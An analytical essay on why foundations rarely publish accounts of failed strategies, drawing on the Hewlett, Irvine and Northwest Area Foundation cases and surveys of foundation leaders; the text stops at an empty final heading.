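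If the lead pipe campaign fails, its funder could report that staff had put the odds of success at one in four, and that after two years only one of the ten councils had asked the state for money. It could add that it had planned to stop if fewer than three did, but gave another $500,000 anyway. Other funders can't do much with a confession that only says change takes time and the funder should have listened more to residents.

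A fuller failure report includes the original prediction, so readers can see how wrong the funder was, and when warning signs appeared, so they can tell a mistake from bad luck. It also includes the decision that should have been different, so other funders know what to avoid, and the cost, so they know how much avoiding it matters.

### Three plans for poor communities

In 1996, Hewlett agreed to back the Neighborhood Improvement Initiative, a ten-year, $20 million project in three neighbourhoods near San Francisco Bay: West Oakland, the Mayfair area of San Jose, and East Palo Alto. Three community foundations, which are local charities that pool money from many donors, managed the work. They dealt with residents through existing local groups and new ones set up for the purpose. Hewlett wanted visible improvements in residents' lives, and local organisations strong enough to continue after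 it left.

East Palo Alto joined last. Kavanaugh (2000), in *East Palo Alto Gets Big Gift*, reported that Hewlett gave three organisations there $460,000 to help residents write a plan for their neighbourhoods. If the plan won approval, Hewlett would pay $4.5 million over six years to carry it out. Arguments about who was in charge were likely, because residents wrote the plan without controlling its approval and a community foundation acted as an intermediary between them and Hewlett.

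Irvine wanted to improve the school results of poor children. Its founding trust restricted its support for public bodies, so the foundation had little experience of public schools and chose to work through after-school programmes. It launched Communities Organizing Resources to Advance Learning (CORAL) in 1999 and eventually promised five Californian cities $2 million a year each for six years, or $60 million in all. Local nonprofits would run the programmes, after a long process of community organising to agree on what to offer. Irvine also hoped the families and groups involved would later campaign for better schools across the state.

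The Northwest Area Foundation had the largest plan. In 1998, it announced it would spend $200 million over ten years, and a year later it narrowed its mission to reducing poverty. Its president, Stauber, argued that antipoverty efforts are more likely to succeed if communities own them. The foundation set aside three-quarters of the money for long-term partnerships, called Ventures, with up to 16 communities. Each community first spent 18 to 24 months planning, during which the foundation typically invested at least $600,000. If the foundation liked the plan, the community could receive about $10 million.

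### Who wrote the reports

Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester, specialists in community development, interviewed about two dozen people inside and outside the Hewlett Foundation for *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change*. The foundation announced the report in 2007 and called the initiative under review "an acknowledged disappointment."

Irvine chose an author who was much closer to the events. *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative* (Walker, 2007) discloses that Walker's former firm, Public/Private Ventures (P/PV), had helped to redirect CORAL, and that he was biased towards thinking the process useful. Walker had a conflict of interest, but his report is very detailed. Irvine let him read internal documents and interview board members, and the report quotes from board minutes.

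The consultancy FSG Social Impact Advisors wrote Northwest Area Foundation's *Gaining Perspective* (2011), using documents and interviews with staff, board members, grantees and critics. FSG examined how the foundation had behaved and did not try to measure whether poverty had fallen.

### What each foundation expected

In June 1998, Irvine's staff told the board that research already supported the idea that community education improves school performance. They thought the foundation only had to show that it could work on a large scale. Walker examined the evidence for this claim and found correlations, strong advocacy and many inspiring stories, but no reliable scientific evidence. Nobody knew whether any after-school programme would do, or whether children needed a particular kind of teaching for a particular number of hours.

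This is the best part of the report, because it shows the exact claim that the largest project in Irvine's history was based on. It also shows that some board members had doubts. Several had wondered whether to fund advocacy directly, and early discussions raised the problem of how the programme could make more than a marginal difference without involving schools.

Northwest Area's plan was that within ten years, at least 200 communities that had worked with the foundation would be "demonstrably better off". The foundation never settled what "better off" meant. One staff member told FSG, "We didn't define success – and we certainly didn't define failure." The target is also hard to believe given the budget. If 16 communities received $150 million, the other 184 would have to share $50 million, or about $270,000 each for the whole decade.

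In *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007), Paul Brest of Hewlett and James Canales, then Irvine's president, discussed their two reports. They wrote that Hewlett's neighbourhood project also began without a clear definition of success. Hewlett evaluated how the work was going from the beginning, but it added ways to measure results only towards the end, too late to affect the project. Because Hewlett had never clearly defined success, it is hard to say how far short it fell.

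### When the warning signs appeared

Irvine tried out its plan in Pasadena, and the first year went badly. The lead organisation bought a former YMCA building with Irvine's support. Other groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that children from poorer areas would have trouble getting there. Many participants had not realised that the lead organisation would also hand out Irvine's money. The groups also rejected Irvine's idea of focusing on particular educational milestones, such as reading at grade level by the fourth grade.

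Staff recorded these problems in internal memos but treated them as lessons for the next cities. They asked for more consultants and more planning time, and chose four more cities over the next 18 months. Board minutes show that several members were worried, but the staff's enthusiasm outweighed their concerns.

Irvine had planned for all five cities to be fully operating by 2003. In May of that year, the evaluators rated most of the programmes low for quality. (Candid, an organisation that collects information about foundations, dates this to 2004 in *Public Crisis and Internal Struggle*, but Irvine had already hired P/PV to deal with the problems by January 2004.) Irvine had spent more than $30 million, but far fewer children had enrolled than planned. Homework help was the only activity with a direct educational component, and by then new research suggested that it does little for children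 who lack basic literacy.

Northwest Area's first serious warning came from the Yakima Valley in Washington state. The leadership of the foundation's team there changed three times between January and August 2001, when the foundation abandoned the project. The following year, a resident sued the foundation for $1.25 million that it had allegedly promised the community to finish its plan. The foundation denied making the promise, and the suit failed.

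The foundation then made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2003, it began planning with a coalition of American Indian organisations in several cities, but in January 2006 it turned down their plan, which left the organisations "completely shocked". Meanwhile, several of the existing partnerships had gone back to the planning stage. The foundation began to revise its strategy only in 2007, about five years after the lawsuit.

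The board had made itself less able to notice these signs. In 2000, it adopted a system in which members set broad policy and left decisions about particular partnerships to staff. That system may be reasonable for a foundation with a proven method, but Northwest Area was trying something entirely new.

At Hewlett, the clearest warning was in West Oakland, where the project soon collapsed. Brest and Canales attribute this to mistrust of outsiders, rival factions among local leaders, and disagreements with the funders about governance. Participants often couldn't discuss their differences productively. Their article doesn't date the collapse, so readers can't tell whether Hewlett could have used the lesson in East Palo Alto.

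### Which decision should have been different

Irvine's clearest mistake was to expand to four more cities before it had evidence from Pasadena that the programme helped children learn. This conclusion follows from Walker's account, although Walker doesn't single out the decision. One of Walker's six lessons is to be cautious when staff or grantees ask for more time, money and help. Irvine initially responded to its problems by providing all three, but its best sites did not need extra time, and performance did not improve with extra money.

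Walker also recommends scheduling a midpoint outside review from the start, so that it doesn't depend on someone admitting to a problem. Irvine's review happened partly by luck. A stock market fall had cut the foundation's assets by 20 percent, which made its most expensive project an obvious target. The foundation's leadership had also changed, and new board members wanted firm standards of accountability. Walker thinks inertia might otherwise have prevented the review.

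Other safeguards had already failed. CORAL had a national advisory committee, but it met only once or twice a year and mostly heard prepared presentations. Several members P/PV later spoke to knew little about how badly things were going. A board member told Walker that trustees had been too polite to press staff on whether after-school programmes worked. Walker therefore suggests a board subcommittee or a staff review team that meets regularly.

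Northwest Area's most expensive decision was to commit $150 million to an untested method. The planning periods helped the foundation decide whether to work with a particular community, but they did not test whether the method itself worked. The ten-year contracts then made it hard to stop. When its investments lost value, the foundation could not move money to better uses, and several contracts were still running in 2011.

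The foundation's chief executive wrote in the foreword that philanthropists who try new things should expect to fail fairly often. Hits-based funders would agree, but they rely on making many different bets. Northwest Area's partnerships all used the same untested approach, so if it was wrong, most would probably fail together. A board member sensibly concluded that a foundation should limit the share of its programme that goes to high-risk work.

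FSG found a smaller mistake that would be easier to avoid. The foundation mentioned the possibility of $10 million at the start of its conversations with poor communities. This led people to focus on pleasing the foundation, although its purpose had been to treat them as equals.

The lessons Brest and Canales list from Hewlett are more general. They are to set clear goals, keep relationships candid and respectful, and learn throughout a project. Few funders would disagree with any of these, which suggests that they don't settle any hard choices. *Making Community Improvements* (2007), from the local blog EPA Today, quotes a conclusion from *Hard Lessons* that is more useful because it could persuade a foundation not to start. The researchers warned that this work doesn't suit every foundation, and that some will find it too messy, too political or too hard to assess.

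### Who takes the blame

Brest said that Hewlett, as the funder, was responsible for finding respectful ways to keep the initiative on track. Cohen (2011), who had previously led a group that monitors foundations, was less impressed in *Foundations Embrace Failure*. He read Hewlett as partly suggesting that the neighbourhoods had not been ready for its help. That is a poor excuse, because a foundation that picks a neighbourhood that isn't ready has also made a mistake.

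Canales had been a vice president at Irvine when CORAL began, and he accepted some of the responsibility in the foreword to Walker's report. This is unusual because, as he pointed out, foundations find it much easier to criticise their former leaders. Walker mostly blames incentives. Irvine's CORAL staff controlled every part of the project, including its evaluation, and their jobs depended on its survival. Grantees did not want to learn unfamiliar work for less money. This explanation doesn't hold any individual to account, but it is probably more useful to other foundations, because their staff are different but face the same incentives.

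Northwest Area blamed itself, but largely for decisions made under an earlier president, Stauber, who left in 2007. The chief executive who published the report took over in 2008. She or he did not use the change of leadership as an excuse, and listed five major risks that the foundation had taken at once. These included placing many of its biggest bets on newly formed organisations and working almost entirely without government or other funders.

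Cohen thought Northwest Area's basic idea was wrong, as well as the way the foundation carried it out. In his view, it had overridden the way local people already governed themselves and created new organisations when it should have strengthened existing ones. The foundation accepted the point about organisations and now gives grants to established groups.

### What happened after Irvine changed course

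P/PV advised Irvine to drop or shrink most of the programme and concentrate on teaching third and fourth graders to read and write. The groups in Pasadena had rejected a similar focus about five years earlier. The table uses Walker's figures.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Homework help, art, music and sport | Structured reading and writing lessons, with art or sport |
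| Quality | Mostly low | Good to high for literacy in four of the five cities |
| Annual grant per city | $2 million until 2003 | $1.2 million from 2004 |
| Cost per child | More than double what public funding could support | No figure |
| Children's progress | Evaluators had too little data | Greater where the teaching was better |

The programmes clearly improved, but how much the children learned because of them is less certain. Interim results showed that children made more progress in literacy where the teaching was better, but the better programmes may also have attracted more motivated families. The children who were furthest behind improved most, but people with very low scores often do better on a second test because some of them had a bad day the first time.

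P/PV was also in an awkward position, because it was evaluating a programme it had helped to design. According to the James Irvine Foundation's *What Matters, What Works*, the firm evaluated CORAL during the school years from 2004 to 2006 while also managing the changes. Its final report, released in early 2008, again linked high-quality literacy teaching to academic gains.

The improvement relied on P/PV staff time that cost about $500,000 a year, or $100,000 for each city. CORAL served about 5,000 children, and if that is roughly the number who attended each year, the grants and P/PV's time together came to about $1,300 a child. American funders typically paid $1,000 to $2,000 a child each year for such programmes, so the new version may have been affordable. Irvine gave up on its second goal of building broad coalitions to campaign for better schools, though some people from the five cities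 became advocates for after-school programmes.

Northwest Area changed more. It went back to being mainly a grantmaker, looked for other funders to work with, and started considering risk in every funding decision. In spring 2011, a few months after publishing its report, it hired Wilder Research to review its new grantmaking. This was a good sign because the new strategy was only about three years old and the foundation could still change it.

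### What the failures cost

Money is the easiest loss to state, but even the dollar figure can be confusing. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Northwest Areas Foundation Takes Stock of $200M Mistake* (2011) used the size of the whole plan. One person in Cohen's survey called Ventures alone a "$100 million mistake", which would fit ten partnerships at about $10 million each. Neither figure is quite right as the cost of failure, because some of the money bought useful things, such as Horizons, a programme that trained local leaders in small rural towns. FSG reported that people largely thought Horizons had succeeded at building leadership, although its effect on poverty was unclear.

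Brest and Canales wrote that the project on which Hewlett spent $20 million left Mayfair and East Palo Alto better off, with organisations that continued to run education, youth and safety programmes. They didn't try to estimate how much more good the money could have done elsewhere, which is the more important question.

Communities and earlier grantees also suffered losses. Residents of the Yakima Valley spent months in planning meetings and got no long-term funding, and FSG reported that some people considered the foundation's worst efforts harmful. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Changing Course* reported that many earlier grantees regretted losing a possible source of support when the foundation adopted its new approach. Foundations rarely count such losses, perhaps because other people bear them.

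The table shows how far each account meets the standard. For Hewlett, it uses the version that Brest published with Canales.

| | Irvine | Northwest Area | Hewlett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | Clear, with the evidence staff gave for it | 200 communities, but no definition of "better off" | Broad aims and no definition of success |
| Warning signs | Dated, starting with the test city | Dated, starting with Yakima | Described but not dated |
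| Decision that should have differed | Expanding too early, though readers must infer this | Committing most of the money without a pilot | Measuring results too late |
| Cost | Spending before the review, but no final cost per child | Planned spending and some harm to communities | Total spending |

Irvine's report comes closest, even though its author had the clearest conflict of interest. The author disclosed that bias and showed readers the board minutes, which can be more useful than general lessons from an independent author.

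### Making failure routine

All three reports followed a crisis or an expensive disappointment, and a foundation that waits for one will publish very few reports. Irvine's report also followed a scandal over a former president's pay, which Canales told Candid had made the foundation want to be more open.

Hewlett's internal contest for disappointing grants was a more regular way to report failure. Remaley reports in *Foundations Fail at Failing* that every department had to take part. This meant nobody stood out for admitting a failure. But departments chose their own examples, so they could pick a small grant that didn't make anyone important look bad. The contest also covered single grants, whereas the most expensive mistakes at Irvine and Northwest Area involved whole strategies. Outsiders couldn't learn from the entries unless Hewlett published them.

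Remaley found four years of annual progress reports on the Irvine Foundation's website and praised them for being frank about both successes and failures.

Engineers Without Borders Canada, a charity that works on development projects, mainly in Africa, went further. In 2008, it began publishing an annual failure report in which staff and volunteers described their own mistakes. Publishing failures is riskier for a charity than for a foundation, because a charity needs donors, who can take their money elsewhere. Hewlett has an endowment, so it could publish the entries to its contest without losing income.

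## How rare is it for a foundation to admit failure, and why?

Very few foundations publish anything like Irvine's report. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that studies foundations, checked 73 foundation websites and found that only four (about 5 percent) shared lessons from projects that had not succeeded. Chief executives blame a lack of time, cautious trustees and fear of embarrassment. All of these probably matter, but the evidence best fits the explanation that publishing a failure takes work and almost nobody rewards a foundation for doing it. Many foundations also don't know which of their strategies failed.

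### How much do foundations publish?

The website figures come from *Sharing What Matters* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2016). Almost 90 percent of the sites listed the foundation's goals, and 75 percent described its strategies. Only 21 percent had any information on which strategies had or hadn't worked, and 4 percent (three sites) included a full assessment of the foundation's performance.

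Even the four sites that discussed failed projects mostly did so in passing. Hewlett mentioned in its plan for conservation in western North America that it did not expect to meet its goal of conserving half of the priority land within five years. City Bridge Trust, a London funder, reported that the building work it had paid for to improve access for disabled people was sometimes "a nightmare". These admissions are useful, but they don't explain how a foundation came to make a decision it now regrets.

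A count of websites misses what foundations share in other ways, so surveys are a useful check. Two surveys asked senior evaluation staff, mostly at foundations giving at least $10 million a year, who sees evaluation findings. The 2015 figures are from *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2016), and the 2019 figures are from Beer and colleagues.

| Audience | 2015: "quite a bit" or "a lot" | 2019: very often | 2019: rarely or never |
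|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 77% | 56% | 11% |
| Foundation staff | 66% | 45% | 11% |
| Board | 47% | 24% | 31% |
| Grantees | 28% | 25% | 40% |
| Other foundations | 17% | 5% | 64% |
| General public | 14% | 6% | 62% |

The answer options changed between the surveys, so the drop from 14 to 6 percent for sharing with the public doesn't show that foundations became more secretive. Beer and colleagues concluded that foundations were no more likely to share findings externally in 2019 than in 2015. Both surveys cover good news as well as bad, so they probably overstate how often foundations publish failures.

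Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Learning and Evaluation* (2025) reports that 85 percent of grantmakers said they used their evaluation data to share findings with other grantmakers, up from 47 percent in 2011. This seems to conflict with the 2019 survey, in which 64 percent rarely or never shared findings with other grantmakers. But the two surveys reached different kinds of funders, and a foundation that discusses one evaluation with one peer could probably count as sharing in the newer survey and as "rarely" sharing in the older one. Foundations may well be talking to each other more, but these figures don't cover sharing with the public or separate failures from successes.

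Chief executives describe their own foundations as fairly open. In the 2017 survey behind Buteau and Glickman's study, about three-quarters said their foundation published at least some of what it knew about what was working, and nearly 60 percent said the same about what was not working. A single sentence in an annual report would count as "at least some." Only a quarter of the invited chief executives replied, and those whose foundations had already paid for a CEP assessment were more likely to reply, so the sample probably overrepresents foundations interested in feedback.

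Little of this knowledge seems to reach other foundations or grantees. Only 6 percent of the same chief executives said they knew quite a bit about what was not working at foundations with similar goals. Grantees rated their funders 5.6 out of 7 for overall openness but 4.5 for openness about what the funders had tried without success, the lowest rating that Buteau and colleagues reported.

### What chief executives say stops them

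CEP has asked chief executives about this twice. For a study published in 2016, 145 of them picked from a list of things that limited their foundation's openness in general. In 2017, it interviewed 41, who talked about why foundations don't share more of what they learn.

| Reason | Ticked from a list (2016 study) | Given in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Too little staff time, skill or money | 31% (time only) | More than half |
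| Cautious board, or pressure from it | 25% | 34% |
| Reluctance to admit failure | Not on the list | 37% |
| Doubt about what would be useful to others | Not on the list | About a third |
| Work might be misunderstood | 22% | No figure |
| Risk to grantees from revealing projects | 22% | No figure |
| Grantees might lose other funding | 19% | No figure |
| Opponents would learn too much | 6% | No figure |
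| Nothing | 24% | No figure |

The 37 and 34 percent figures probably come from the 41 interviews, although the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018) attributed them to the survey of 119 chief executives. Buteau and Glickman list the open-ended survey questions they analysed, and neither asks why foundations don't share more, while the interviews did cover sharing failures. The percentages themselves fit either source, because they could be 15 and 14 people out of 41 or 44 and 40 out of 119.

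If the figures rest on 41 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true share of chief executives who would cite reluctance could be anywhere from about 22 to 52 percent. The Chronicle also wrote that chief executives hesitate to share failures, but in the study they were describing foundations in general, and people may see embarrassment more easily in their colleagues than in themselves.

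Almost a quarter of the chief executives in the earlier study said that nothing limited their openness, which is also odd because three-quarters said their foundation was not open enough. Stated motives are therefore only a starting point, and each explanation needs checking against what foundations do.

### Is it too much work for too few readers?

Lack of capacity was the most common reason given for not publishing more. Some evidence supports it, since chief executives of larger foundations reported publishing more of what they knew, as we would expect if staff time were the obstacle. One interviewee would rather put money back into a programme than spend it on a report about it.

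But a foundation's capacity to share findings depends partly on its priorities. In the 2015 survey, 57 percent of respondents spent time sharing evaluation findings outside their foundation, and only 9 percent of those called it a top priority. Seventy-one percent thought their foundation invested too little in it. In response, Fay Twersky of Hewlett noted that a foundation can publish a short summary when the full evaluation is too technical. This still takes some work, as Hewlett's staff found when they tried to present sensitive findings without harming grantees, but it costs far less than the evaluation did.

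Some chief executives doubted that anyone would read such reports, and one asked whether foundations were just sending them "out into the ether". But the Wallace Foundation's evaluation and research reports were downloaded nearly 680,000 times in one year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Embrace Evaluation but Not Transparency, Study Finds* (2016). Not everyone who downloads a report reads it, and people may be more interested in research about schools than in one foundation's account of its failures.

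Surveys give more direct evidence that people want to hear about failures. In a CEP poll, 88 percent of nonprofit leaders wanted foundations to speak more openly about what doesn't work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Open Up About Failed Projects in Hopes Others Can Learn* (2013). Three-quarters of the chief executives Buteau and Glickman surveyed said evidence from similar foundations influenced their own strategies at least somewhat. The doubters may be right about very local projects, but they seem to underestimate the audience for most strategies.

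### No penalty for silence, and little reward for honesty

Reich pointed out that neither the law nor the market forces a foundation to report a failure. This doesn't explain why so few volunteer to, because a foundation with a large endowment should have little to lose by being honest. As Twersky put it, foundations don't have a stock price to worry about.

Community foundations provide a rough test of whether fear of losing money discourages foundations from publishing what isn't working. They raise funds from local donors, who can give elsewhere, and one chief executive told CEP that people donate because they trust the foundation. If this fear matters, community foundations should publish less about what isn't working than foundations with their own endowments, and according to their chief executives, they do. But leaders of community foundations were also more likely to say they invested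 too little in finding out what worked, so they may have less to publish.

The staff who run a strategy have little reason to write up its failure either. In Beer and colleagues' survey, only 5 percent of respondents rated senior managers as excellent at considering evaluation results when judging staff. A programme officer may therefore get no credit for writing an honest account of a failed strategy, and risks little by letting the strategy end quietly.

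This fits one chief executive's description of working at a foundation: "We're so busy looking forward and less concerned about looking back". It also gives less reason to assume that foundations deliberately conceal their failures. If a foundation's staff all move on to the next grant, it will publish no failure reports even if nobody there is afraid to publish one.

### Do grantees hide bad news, or need protection from it?

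Foundations get much of their information from people who want their money. Almost all the chief executives in the 2017 survey said their foundations used site visits, final grant reports and grantees' own stories to learn what was working. Grantees have some control over all three, and if they play down their problems, the foundation knows of fewer problems it could disclose.

The Doris Duke Charitable Foundation tried to remove grantees' incentive to hide failure. It gave arts groups $3.2 million to experiment with ways of reaching more people, and promised not to penalise them if their projects failed. Streb, a dance company in Brooklyn, received $25,000 to attract teenagers. The first attempt failed, Streb published its mixed results online, and the foundation gave it another $25,000. Streb is only one case, but it suggests that grantees will admit failure if funders promise not to penalise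 them for it.

A foundation that knows about a failure may worry that publishing it will hurt the grantee. In the 2016 study, 32 percent of chief executives cited some concern about grantees. Edgington (2016), in *Getting More Transparent about Foundation Results*, explains that this is reasonable because foundations tend to fund the same organisations, so if one foundation reports a failure, the others may stop funding the grantee. Brad Smith, who then headed the Foundation Center, also worried that a foundation might hold grantees up for public criticism mainly to show how open it was.

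When Robert Gallucci was president of MacArthur, he suggested changing grantees' names. That works for a programme with hundreds of grantees but not for one with five, because many foundations list their grants online and readers could identify them. Jo Andrews, who directed a network of European human rights funders, warned that even naming grantees can put them at risk if their work conflicts with government policy.

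Concern for grantees is a good reason to leave out names or details, but it rarely justifies publishing nothing, because a foundation can usually still write about its own decisions. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent more than $1 billion over 30 years trying to improve care for people with chronic illnesses. In 2012, it published a 78-page outside evaluation that blamed unclear priorities and poor coordination at the foundation itself.

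### What do trustees have to lose?

James Canales of Irvine told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that trustees worry that outsiders will conclude their foundation wastes money. About a third of the chief executives in Buteau and Glickman's study said their own board pressured them to withhold failures. Canales and Brest urged other foundations in 2007 to be more candid, but six years later Canales hadn't seen much change.

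Trustees may also be silent about a failure because they haven't heard about it. Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor who has written a history of American foundations, said that presidents and programme officers often gloss over problems because they know many trustees don't want to hear about them. The 2019 survey is consistent with this. Staff rarely or never shared evaluation findings with the board at 31 percent of foundations, and with the chief executive at 11 percent, although some of those boards may just have preferred shorter summaries.

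The damage that trustees fear is hard to find in the best-known cases. Canales was still president of Irvine six years after it published its report, and then became president of the Barr Foundation in Boston. Brest stayed at Hewlett until 2012. Both men won praise for their candour. But these examples may be misleading, because foundations that expected a hostile reaction would have been less likely to publish.

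Sometimes a foundation admits a failure after the public has already found out, when it has little left to protect. The Case Foundation, set up by the AOL founder Steve Case and his wife Jean, helped pay for PlayPumps, a water project in Africa. In 2010, the television programme *Frontline* exposed the project's problems. Jean Case then wrote a blog post that frankly admitted the failure and urged foundations to stop sweeping mistakes "under the carpet".

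### Are foundations afraid of political attack?

In the 2016 study, only 6 percent of chief executives worried that opponents would learn too much about their work. Failure reports were already rare then, so fear of political attack can't be the main reason foundations have long avoided reporting failure. It could still make them more reluctant now.

Pressure on American foundations has grown since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That February, nearly a third of foundations in a Chronicle survey feared retaliation for speaking out, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Widespread Self-Censorship in the Philanthropic Sector*. In September, Trump and Vice President Vance promised to dismantle networks of liberal activists and their funders, and more than 100 philanthropies signed an open letter in reply (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *100-Plus Foundations Stand United as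 White House Goes on the Attack*, 2025).

Foundations have reacted partly by saying less. NCRP, a group that monitors foundations, compared the websites of 773 of the largest American funders with versions saved in 2024. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reported that about one in twelve seemed to have censored itself. Most of the changes it described concerned race, reproductive rights and similar subjects, but the full study, *Hiding In Plain Sight* (2025), adds that some funders removed their lists of grantees or cut information about them. They did so even though few, if any, had come under public scrutiny from the administration by then (The NonProfit Times' *Concerns Spur Foundation Website Changes*).

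Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Methodology* (2025) says that several grantmakers expressed concern about sharing their practices in early 2025, which probably reduced the number of replies. The 85 percent who reported sharing findings with other grantmakers may therefore come from a sample missing some of the most cautious funders.

By June 2026, the Council on Foundations, which represents about 1,000 organisations, was encouraging its members to emphasise their good works. *Foundations are emphasizing their community services to counter narratives of fraud* (Pollard, 2026) describes the campaign as a response to claims that the very rich use philanthropy to commit fraud and fund partisan projects. A foundation facing such claims would be reluctant to announce that it had wasted $60 million. A decline in failure reports is likely but unproven, because none of this evidence measures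 them directly.

Leaders still seem willing to criticise foundations as a group. In CEP's May 2026 surveys, most leaders acknowledged that foundations had not been very effective in supporting nonprofits hurt by the administration's actions (The NonProfit Times' *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (2026)). This admission is much easier than a failure report, because they don't have to name a strategy of their own that went wrong.

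### Do foundations know what failed?

CEP's researchers objected to the common assumption that foundations know what went wrong and keep it to themselves. In a post announcing the 2018 study, CEP called the real story more nuanced. Some failures may go unreported because the foundation hasn't noticed them.

There is good evidence that many foundations don't notice their failures. In the 2015 survey, only 20 percent of respondents thought their foundation accurately understood what it had achieved for the people it ultimately wanted to help, while 46 percent thought it accurately understood its effects on grantees, which are easier to see. Among the chief executives surveyed in 2017, 42 percent said they put too little time and money into learning what worked. Those who thought they understood their successes better also published more about them.

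Foundations may publish less about their failures than their successes largely because they know less about them. The share of chief executives whose foundations published at least some of what they knew about what was working was about 18 percentage points higher than the share whose foundations did so for what wasn't. Similarly, the share who understood their successes well was about 22 points higher than the share who understood their failures well. The questions used different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

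Vague goals make the problem worse. If a foundation promises to "strengthen communities", its staff can always find a community that got stronger. Hewlett's plan to influence 10 percent of individual giving was much easier to judge, even if the number was a poor choice. Robin Hood, a charity that funds work against poverty in New York, goes further by estimating how much each project will reduce poverty before funding it. A project that falls short after one year gets a second year and extra help, but loses its funding if it still hasn't done enough by the third. In 2013, Robin Hood promised to publish all its evaluations by the end of that year.

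A clear goal doesn't help outsiders if the foundation never reports its progress. Publish What You Fund's *Promises versus progress* examined foundations' commitments to give more money to local organisations, and found that only the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation had published updates. A foundation with a vague goal can avoid admitting failure, but some admit it anyway. Hewlett and Northwest Area never properly defined success for their neighbourhood and poverty programmes, but both published accounts of what went wrong.

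Foundations also withhold evaluations they already have, which ignorance can't explain. In 2019, the chief executive saw evaluation findings at least somewhat often at 89 percent of foundations, while the public rarely or never saw them at 62 percent. These groups must overlap, so at least 51 percent of foundations had findings that the chief executive saw but the public seldom did. Some of those findings were surely too dull or unclear to publish, but it is unlikely that half of all large foundations had nothing worth sharing.

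The two explanations therefore apply at different stages. Many foundations never learn that a strategy failed, because they set vague goals, spend little on evaluation and rely on grantees to tell them how the work is going. Those that do learn of a failure usually have no strong reason to publish it, so even mild fear, such as a board's caution or concern for a vulnerable grantee, is enough to stop them.

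### Is it easier to admit a predecessor's failure?

The best-known published failures have something in common. In each case, the foundation had a new president by the time it published.

| Strategy | Began | President then | Published | President at publication | Chance of a new president by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett, neighbourhoods | 1996 | Brest's predecessor | 2007 | Brest (from 2000) | 73% |
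| Northwest Area, poverty | 1998 | Stauber | 2011 | Stauber's successor (from 2008) | 79% |
| Irvine, after-school programmes | 1999 | Canales's predecessor | 2007 | Canales (from 2003) | 61% |
| Hewlett, individual giving | 2006 | Brest | 2014 | Kramer (from 2012) | 61% |
| MacArthur, nuclear weapons | 2015 | Stasch | 2021 | Stasch's successor (from 2019) | 51% |

An obvious explanation is that a new president can admit failure without taking the blame. Schambra made a similar argument in 2014, that the real reason Hewlett gave up on donors was its change of president.

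The last column shows why the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Beer and colleagues found that 30 percent of foundations had changed their chief executive in the previous three years. If that rate is typical, a foundation has a 70 percent chance of keeping its president for three years and about a 39 percent chance of keeping the same one for eight. Each of the five foundations was then more likely than not to have a new president, whether or not it had a failure to report, though for MacArthur the chance was only slightly above half. Multiplying the five chances gives about an 11 percent chance that all five would have a new president, so the whole pattern could be a coincidence.

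These cases are famous examples, not a random sample, and people noticed the pattern only after reading them, so an 11 percent chance is weaker evidence than it might seem. Including MacArthur is also generous, because the foundation said only that it saw no clear path to its goals and never called the strategy a failure.

Some foundation leaders, though, have admitted failures they could not blame on a predecessor. Bill Gates wrote in 2009 that many of the small schools his own foundation had paid for had not improved students' results. Jean Case was still running the foundation that had backed PlayPumps when she acknowledged that project's failure.

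Some foundation leaders also helped to admit failures that were partly their own. Brest led Hewlett for more than half of the neighbourhood project's life, so he couldn't treat it as someone else's mistake. He had also launched the donor strategy, and he appeared in the video about it. Canales accepted some of the blame at Irvine.

New presidents may matter for a less personal reason, which is that their arrival makes the foundation look harder at its old strategies. *How Do You Measure Up?* (Coffman and Beer, 2016) lists a new president among the internal causes of change at foundations. In the 2019 survey, foundations that had recently changed their chief executive were somewhat more likely to have revised their overall strategy and reorganised their staff. A new president who reviews everything will probably find some strategies that aren't working, and will have to give grantees a reason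 for ending them. The failure report would then be a by-product of the review.

Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right, or whether there is a real pattern to explain. A proper test would compare published failures with similar strategies that failed without a public report, and check whether the foundations in the second group changed presidents less often. That comparison is hard to make because those foundations haven't said what failed.

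## Do retrospectives and failure reports improve later grants?

Reviews often change what a foundation does next, but there is little evidence that the new grants do more good than the old ones would have. There is even less evidence that a published failure report improves other foundations' grants. As of December 2026, no public study was found that compared the later results of funders who read such a report with those of similar funders who didn't.

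A researcher could test whether failure reports improve later grants by sending Irvine's report to a random half of 40 foundations planning neighbourhood programmes. Five years later, the researcher could check how many in each group had expanded their programmes before they had results from their first site. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from surveys, a few well-documented cases, and research on aid agencies, which rate thousands of projects on a common scale.

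### What foundations say they do with evaluations

Buteau and Glickman interviewed 41 foundation chief executives, and 80 percent said their foundation used what it knew about its work to make decisions, such as whether to continue, redirect or end a strategy. One described moving money between programmes and policy after an evaluation. But few chief executives would tell a researcher that they ignore evidence, and decisions that take evidence into account can still be bad.

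Chief executives know much less about what other foundations have learned, especially from failure. In the accompanying survey, only 6 percent knew quite a bit about what wasn't working at similar foundations. Forty percent knew very little or nothing about it, while only 16 percent knew that little about what was working. Most still use evidence from such foundations, so they are probably learning mainly from successes, which can mislead them. If ten foundations try the same method and two succeed, a funder who hears only from those two will think the method nearly always works.

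Evaluation staff see many obstacles to using evaluations. In the 2019 survey by Beer and colleagues, the most common difficulty was getting meaningful insights. Sixty-two percent had trouble using the results in the foundation's future work, and 57 percent rated senior managers as poor or fair at setting an example by using evaluations in their own decisions.

According to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, 96 percent of grantmakers conducted evaluations in 2025, up from 77 percent in 2017, and more of them now use the data to plan programmes. These figures come from funders' own accounts and don't measure whether the plans got better.

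### Did later decisions get better?

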